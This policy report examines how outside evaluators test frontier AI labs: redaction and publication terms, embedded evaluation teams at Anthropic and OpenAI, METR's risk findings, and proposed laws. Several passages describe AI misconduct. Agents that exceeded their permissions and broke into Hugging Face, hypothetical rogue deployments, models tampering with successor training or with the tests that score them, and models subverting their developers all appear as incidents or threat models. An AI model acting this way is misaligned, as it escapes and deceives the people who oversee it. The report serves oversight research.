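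Whether a release is justified depends partly on things that no test of the model measures, such as how much good it would do and whether similar models are already available. A developer may reasonably release a model that crosses a threshold if the protections are strong enough, and may have good reason to hold back a model that crosses none. Jain explained the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra by citing a high bar for safety and alignment, which is a broader standard than whether a model has reached a particular level of ability.

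Threshold policies used to include stronger commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the third version of Anthropic's RSP for dropping the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to be in the wrong place, but it also means that an evaluator can prove a model has crossed a threshold and still not know whether Anthropic will delay the release.

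## Publishing the findings

An evaluator can't stop a release, but it can tell the public what it found if its agreement with the developer allows it. The two sides should settle the terms for publication before testing starts, because a developer that has just received a bad result has an incentive to read an unclear clause in its own favour.

### Terms to agree in advance

The agreement should state who has the final say over the text. A developer with a veto can block the whole report, while one with a right to redact can only remove parts of it. A very broad right to redact comes close to a veto, however, because the developer can remove the evidence for the report's conclusions, and few readers will be persuaded without it.

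The grounds for redaction matter for the same reason. "Non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. A narrower list might include instructions for getting past safeguards, security details and training methods. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is worth having but hard to enforce, because most unfavourable findings from inside a company depend on confidential information, and OpenAI could nearly always cite confidentiality as its reason.

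Constantin reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers what to do. Security researchers have a similar custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, so an AI evaluator should be free to publish when the time runs out, whether or not the developer has replied. But 90 days would often be too long for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about two months after GPT-5.5.

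An evaluator also needs permission to describe the limits on its work, including whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its pilot with OpenAI. Without them, readers can't tell whether a report is thin because the evaluator had little evidence or because parts of it were redacted.

Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. At OpenAI, these follow the same process as disputes over access, which ends with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it can compare them with the published version.

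### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks that followed, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

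The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. According to one of the two people, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures could make the evaluation worse. Employees may say less when a colleague is listening, and a ban that applied to whole organisations would have kept METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it now does.

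Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what a company considers crucial intellectual property. This can lead to arguments and redactions.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new firms must let it review and approve their reports until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that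 evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. Anthropic's reason for requiring new evaluators to get its approval for their reports is not very convincing, because it could correct mistakes by commenting on drafts without having the power to block them. The approval rule may also apply to Accenture, which Anthropic named as an evaluator only in September.

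More permissive terms may already exist. Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

### How the terms compare

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the developer can remove or block | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in a system card (METR on Claude Mythos 5.1) | Anthropic publishes it, and METR signs off on the text | Anthropic can edit METR's draft | Whatever both sides accept in the summary |
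| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | METR, unless Anthropic uses its veto | The whole review | METR could announce that the review was under way |
| Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Certain sensitive findings; in METR's November report, any non-public information | In the November report, whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
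| Anthropic's terms with new firms | Anthropic must approve the report | Potentially the whole report | Not public |
| OpenAI's November 2026 protocols (Apollo and Transluce) | The evaluator | Confidential information, employees' remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and, for Transluce, results on internal-only models | How the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Testing by CAISI | The US government | Not public | Very little, since CAISI no longer publishes its research |

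METR has more freedom to publish its findings about Anthropic than it had in the spring, when Anthropic could veto its report. Anthropic did not use the veto, even though METR (2026) called the company's evidence inadequate. But an evaluator that knows the developer can block its report may soften it in advance, without readers knowing. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

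OpenAI's terms are more specific about the grounds for redaction, but they bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce will have access to at least one of these. This is a serious gap, because if Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its users inside OpenAI, the safety committee would learn of it but the public would not. METR had more freedom in its November report on Anthropic, since it could publish its main conclusions even though they drew on data about unreleased models.

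The public learns least from government tests. CAISI can't publish some of its work because it is classified, but that doesn't explain why it stopped publishing research altogether. UK AISI publishes some results, including the unflattering ones on GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't routinely publish its findings on every model, and ministers may mention its work without giving any results. On November 30, 2026, an MP asked about Anthropic's pause in releasing its next frontier model. In its December 3 reply, which appears in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office assured the MP that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. It gave no findings, although the MP had not asked for any.

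### What employees tell evaluators

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from conversations with employees, but OpenAI's protocols limit how they can use what they learn. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

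Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor failed for two weeks during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and report what it found, subject to redactions. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's remark. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and say that it was less sure about the monitoring, but it couldn't publish the remark.

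This rule has some merit because employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and readers can later hold the company to an official confirmation. But OpenAI has the most control over remarks that no record can confirm, and an employee's account may be the only evidence of them.

Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

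The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given for the dismissals was how they communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have enforced a legitimate rule in a way that frightened other staff. Employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An access agreement could reduce this risk by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with evaluators and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. It should also protect employees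 from punishment if they follow those rules.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

The largest known redactions are in METR's report of November 5, 2026, in which METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers from August 12 to October 29.

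METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

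These redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. Another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it.

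METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was accurate but made the conclusion sound more certain than it was. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

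Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request an unredacted copy of the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying that the redactions removed highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other AI developers. White acknowledged that redacting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

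Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

### Secrecy and the need to check

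Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious actors could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. There is also a safety argument for withholding the commercially sensitive details. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster, according to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would increase the danger.

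But the argument is convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors. Readers can't tell how much of the hidden evidence would help another developer.

Safety risks and trade secrets justify different periods of secrecy. Instructions for a jailbreak are most dangerous before the developer has fixed the weakness, and an evaluator can often publish them afterwards if the same attack doesn't work on other companies' models. A training method may stay valuable for longer, but competitors often find the same methods themselves. An agreement could give each redaction an expiry date, after which the developer would have to justify keeping it.

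Redactions can mislead readers as well as leave them uninformed. Suppose an evaluator has seven pieces of evidence that suggest a high risk and three that suggest a low one. If the developer redacts five of the seven, readers will see two pieces for high risk and three for low, and they may think the evaluator exaggerated the risk. Evaluators should therefore be free to say whether the redacted evidence suggests a high or low risk.

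A second reader, independent of both sides, would help more. They could read the full evidence in confidence and tell the public whether it supports the conclusion. METR did something close to this in March 2026, when it reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with the redactions for the public version. METR's own November report has had no such check. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a parliamentary committee would probably need technical advisers to understand the evidence. These are good reasons to limit the number of readers, but weak reasons to exclude independent readers altogether.

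A developer can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of the report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

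*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If a report didn't appear on schedule, outsiders would know to ask why, even if the evaluator wasn't allowed to explain.

### What to look for in a report

Someone reading a report on outside testing should look for answers to these questions:

- Which version of the model did the evaluator test, with what tools, and on which dates?
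- What claim did the evaluator set out to check?
- Who had the final say over the text, and did the developer remove anything?
- Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see?
- What did the evaluator ask for and not get?
- What was it unable to assess?

OpenAI also recommends that reports specify the claim behind an evaluation, and points out that the harness can change how well a model performs. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard and to say publicly what OpenAI refused it. Apollo has said its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess. Readers should be able to expect these disclosures from every evaluator.

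A report that doesn't mention redactions may still have them, because the agreement may have stopped the evaluator from mentioning them. A developer's summary in a system card may also leave out some of the evaluator's reservations. Readers can compare the summary with the evaluator's own longer report, if it has published one.

When a review has more than one version, the first is usually more revealing. METR recommends reading its original review of Anthropic's February report because someone who reads only the updated version could miss how weak the original argument was.

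## Assessment inside the company before and after release

A developer's staff usually start using a new model well before the public does. They have it write code, run experiments, and help train, test and monitor other models. An outsider who tests the model in the last week before release is too late to influence this early use and learns little about how the company keeps the model under control.

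### What a test at release misses

Apollo Research gives two examples of serious harm that could happen before release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running without people's knowledge or permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Both are still hypothetical, but agents have already caused trouble outside the company testing them. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists three incidents in which Anthropic's internal models got into other organisations' live systems during cybersecurity tests, and a similar incident at Meta.

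Internal use is safer in one way, because the developer runs every copy of the model and can switch them all off, but it has to notice the problem first. OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development after the Hugging Face incident and reported great cost and delays to its research. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want outsiders to find problems early.

Some evidence exists only in the records of training. Suppose a model learns during training to tamper with the tests that score its work, and the developer then trains it to stop. Someone who tests only the finished model may see no tampering. The records would show the tampering and what the developer did about it, and they might also show whether the model stopped or just became harder to catch.

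The risk also depends on the company's practices. Two developers could have identical models, but one lets its model change important code without supervision, while the other has a person approve every change. Tests of the two models would give the same results, although the first developer is taking a much bigger risk. To compare the developers' risks, an evaluator has to know what permissions each model has, who watches it, and what happens when someone reports a problem.

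A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the copy would be hard to keep up to date, because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions. An evaluator would also struggle to check that the copy matched the real systems. An evaluator inside the company can study records of the model's ordinary work, which are less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than test results because most of the time nobody was testing the model.

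### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The nonprofit METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI, instead of assessing one model at a time. It would then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the process had four steps:

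1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
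4. METR wrote one public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, so that they could comment, but they had no right to approve the text.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected making a robust deployment to get substantially easier for agents in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.

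The conclusion was about four companies over one month, so it could cover models that the public had never seen, which a test tied to a release could not have done. The report came out in May and looked more urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not the kind of rogue deployment METR had in mind, but the agents went far beyond what the company had allowed.

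METR disclosed the concessions it had made. Any company could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then dropped out. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary caution, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions, and readers can't tell how much.

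These terms were probably necessary to get four competitors to take part in something new, but they would be hard to justify in a regular assessment. At the least, a company that joins should have to let METR disclose that it has joined, because it would then be embarrassing for the company to leave after seeing an unfavorable draft.

### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

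Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Embedded evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check it. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training methods and finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this first step without waiting for its competitors.

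Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Neither pledge defined "employee-like" access, even though a salesperson and a safety researcher at the same company can open very different files. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a clearer standard, under which evaluators would get the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would also get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them.

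Evaluators responded with their own conditions, including the demands for editorial control and financial independence in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making important decisions. The forum's conditions mostly protect what evaluators can say. Apollo's condition that developers take findings into account is harder to write into a contract, because a developer can give an evaluator every document it wants and still go ahead as planned.

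### The White House accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and identifies four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits.

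The accord covers more companies than the two chief executives' pledges but commits them to less. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor could meet that description by comparing a company's paperwork with a standard, without testing a model or talking to the people who train it.

The accord now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that starts looking for an auditor in December will have few qualified firms to choose from, and the work may go to whichever one can start soonest because of the deadline.

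### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had started work in its offices. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

| Programme | Size and length | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space and internal tools |
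| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | For the first assessment, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
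| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to what its chief executive promised. METR's team can use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This comes near the standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description until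 METR reports on how the arrangement worked in practice.

The company is also in early talks with Hugging Face about acting as an evaluator. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is a weakness of embedded work, because another team can't rerun three months of meetings and conversations as easily as it can rerun a benchmark.

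OpenAI's programmes are narrower. Apollo will examine four claims, in two stages:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developer.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The second claim is the only one that an evaluator could check with something like an ordinary pre-release test. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of internal use. The fourth affects the other three, because a clean record is weak evidence if OpenAI couldn't have seen the problem. For the first stage, Apollo will get unreleased models and checkpoints, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

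METR's alignment assessment covers one OpenAI training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that score well. In a description quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within this run. The run is a sensible choice because it is OpenAI's largest so far, but the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller or older run.

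### Access pledged and access given

OpenAI's evaluators do not have the access that Altman pledged. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". Apollo can explain these limits publicly, so its reports should at least show how they hindered its evaluations.

Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September 12 pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

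OpenAI explains the limits by saying that it bases each evaluator's access on what the evaluation needs. There is a good case for this approach, because it limits the trade secrets an evaluator could accidentally carry to a competitor, and a narrow question is easier to answer in four months than a general one. Apollo itself prefers assessments that test particular claims by the developer.

Embedding evaluators also raises legal concerns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. An evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. While embedding remains voluntary, only the companies that allow it take on this risk.

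Access based on need has a weakness at OpenAI, where the developer largely decides what the evaluation needs. It also works badly for problems nobody has anticipated. An evaluator who can read only the files relevant to an agreed question is unlikely to find a different fault in other files, and finding such faults is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company.

OpenAI could address most of this by widening access as the pilots go on. It intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access for a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the two have not settled the details. That assessment will be a fairer test of Altman's pledge than the first six weeks. If the terms are much the same by then, it will be reasonable to say that Altman has not kept his pledge.

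Access also has to be usable. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators already working in the company would know its systems and have their agreements in place, which should make the next investigation quicker. This is probably the strongest argument for permanent teams over occasional visits.

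### How fast research is moving at Anthropic

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic supplemented benchmark results with evidence from inside the company, including the computing power used in training, staff numbers, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase in pace at 1.9-fold and reports that METR is 95% confident it lies between 1.5-fold and 2.8-fold.

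The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. "About twice" is a fair summary of the evidence, but 1.5 would also have been reasonable.

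METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a sustained doubling because of AI. But METR also considered overall figures of 1.3 and 3 plausible. For those, the same share would give about 1.2 and 2.6, so the company could be well below its threshold or well past it.

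METR also had less access for the study than the arrangement Anthropic announced in October provides. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work. Anthropic's redactions also prevent readers from judging much of the evidence for themselves.

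Even so, no test of a finished model could have produced this estimate, because it concerns how quickly a company is working. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to research accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, annual assessments would be too infrequent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

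### What still needs a test at release

Pre-release testing, the older approach, is still necessary alongside embedded evaluators because several questions are best answered before release. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Altman's pledge.

To find out whether the safeguards work, testers have to attack the product as the public will get it, with the final filters and system prompt. These may not exist until shortly before the launch, so even a team that studied the training run for months can't do this testing earlier.

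OpenAI's first embedded assessments cover alignment, as well as safeguards during training and internal use. None of them tests whether outsiders could misuse the model, such as a customer using it to make a pathogen. Testing for that requires biologists or officials who know classified material, but they don't need to work inside OpenAI. SecureBio can do much of the work in a week or two if it gets the right version of the model.

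Developers keep changing a model until late in development, so the final version still needs a short set of repeat tests, especially if its weights will be public.

Standard tests are also worth keeping because they make it easier to compare companies. METR avoided such comparisons in the Frontier Risk Report, and embedded teams that study different questions under different contracts will find them hard to make. Customers and governments can learn more from the same tasks run on every developer's model. Standard tests also cover companies that have never given an evaluator internal access.

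Embedded assessments and pre-release tests need the same specialists, and few organisations can do either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says some may have to take staff off pre-release tests to fill embedded teams. METR already has six people at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI. It makes sense for METR and Apollo to work mostly inside the companies, since the loss-of-control risks they study begin there. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and safeguards should stay on pre-release tests, which can still keep a dangerous product from reaching the public.

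## Making outside testing a legal duty

Most outside testing happens because a developer agrees to it, so the developer can end it. A law could remove that choice, but lawmakers would have to decide what to require, who may do the testing, what the evaluator gets to see, who pays, and what happens after a bad result. By early December 2026, the EU, several American states and members of Congress had answered these questions quite differently.

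### A duty to test or a duty to audit

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are harms on a very large scale, but doesn't require outsiders to do this. That commitment comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. There are two exemptions:

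- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Few organisations can do this work, so developers may use the second exemption often. Some will do so honestly, but others could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable had applied.

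The Code has no penalties of its own, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must find another way to show compliance. A signatory that skips outside testing doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complied.

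The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Only Illinois requires outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains that the audits cover safety practices. An auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures without finding out what its newest model can do.

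The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would add a similar duty to the state's law. Each large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" every year to report on whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The bill went to the Committee on Science and Technology on July 29. If it doesn't pass by the end of December, it will lapse with the legislature's two-year term.

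A yearly audit can't replace a test before release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within eight months in 2026, so an annual report could cover four models that people were already using.

California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, don't require anyone to test or audit anything. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate them, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

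California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The group would also advise on whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

### The three federal proposals

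*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals in Washington on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Both would rely on IVOs for assessments.

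The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require a set level of human oversight of its research.

None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican backer. The original July version of Trahan's bill had Republican sponsors, but Representative Jay Obernolte, who led that version, hasn't formally joined the revised one.

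The revision also changed how the bill treats state law. The July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

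### Who qualifies and who sets the standard

A legal duty to hire an outside assessor is weak if it doesn't define who qualifies as one. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to outside assessment but doesn't define who may carry it out. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that without a definition, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but the criticism is correct. A company could even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review.

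Under the EU Code, outside evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. These requirements are sensible, but the developer is the first to decide whether an evaluator meets them.

Under New York's bill, a developer could choose any verifier until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could use only verifiers that a state office had accredited. The office would check their technical knowledge, experience of corporate compliance and ability to deal with conflicts of interest. It could also stop a verifier's staff from taking a job with a frontier developer for some time afterwards, which would close one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard.

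The bill's explicit ban on financial stakes applies only before 2029, so the office would have to write a new ban into the accreditation rules to continue it. The bill doesn't bar a verifier from doing other business with the developer in either period, although the office could add that ban too.

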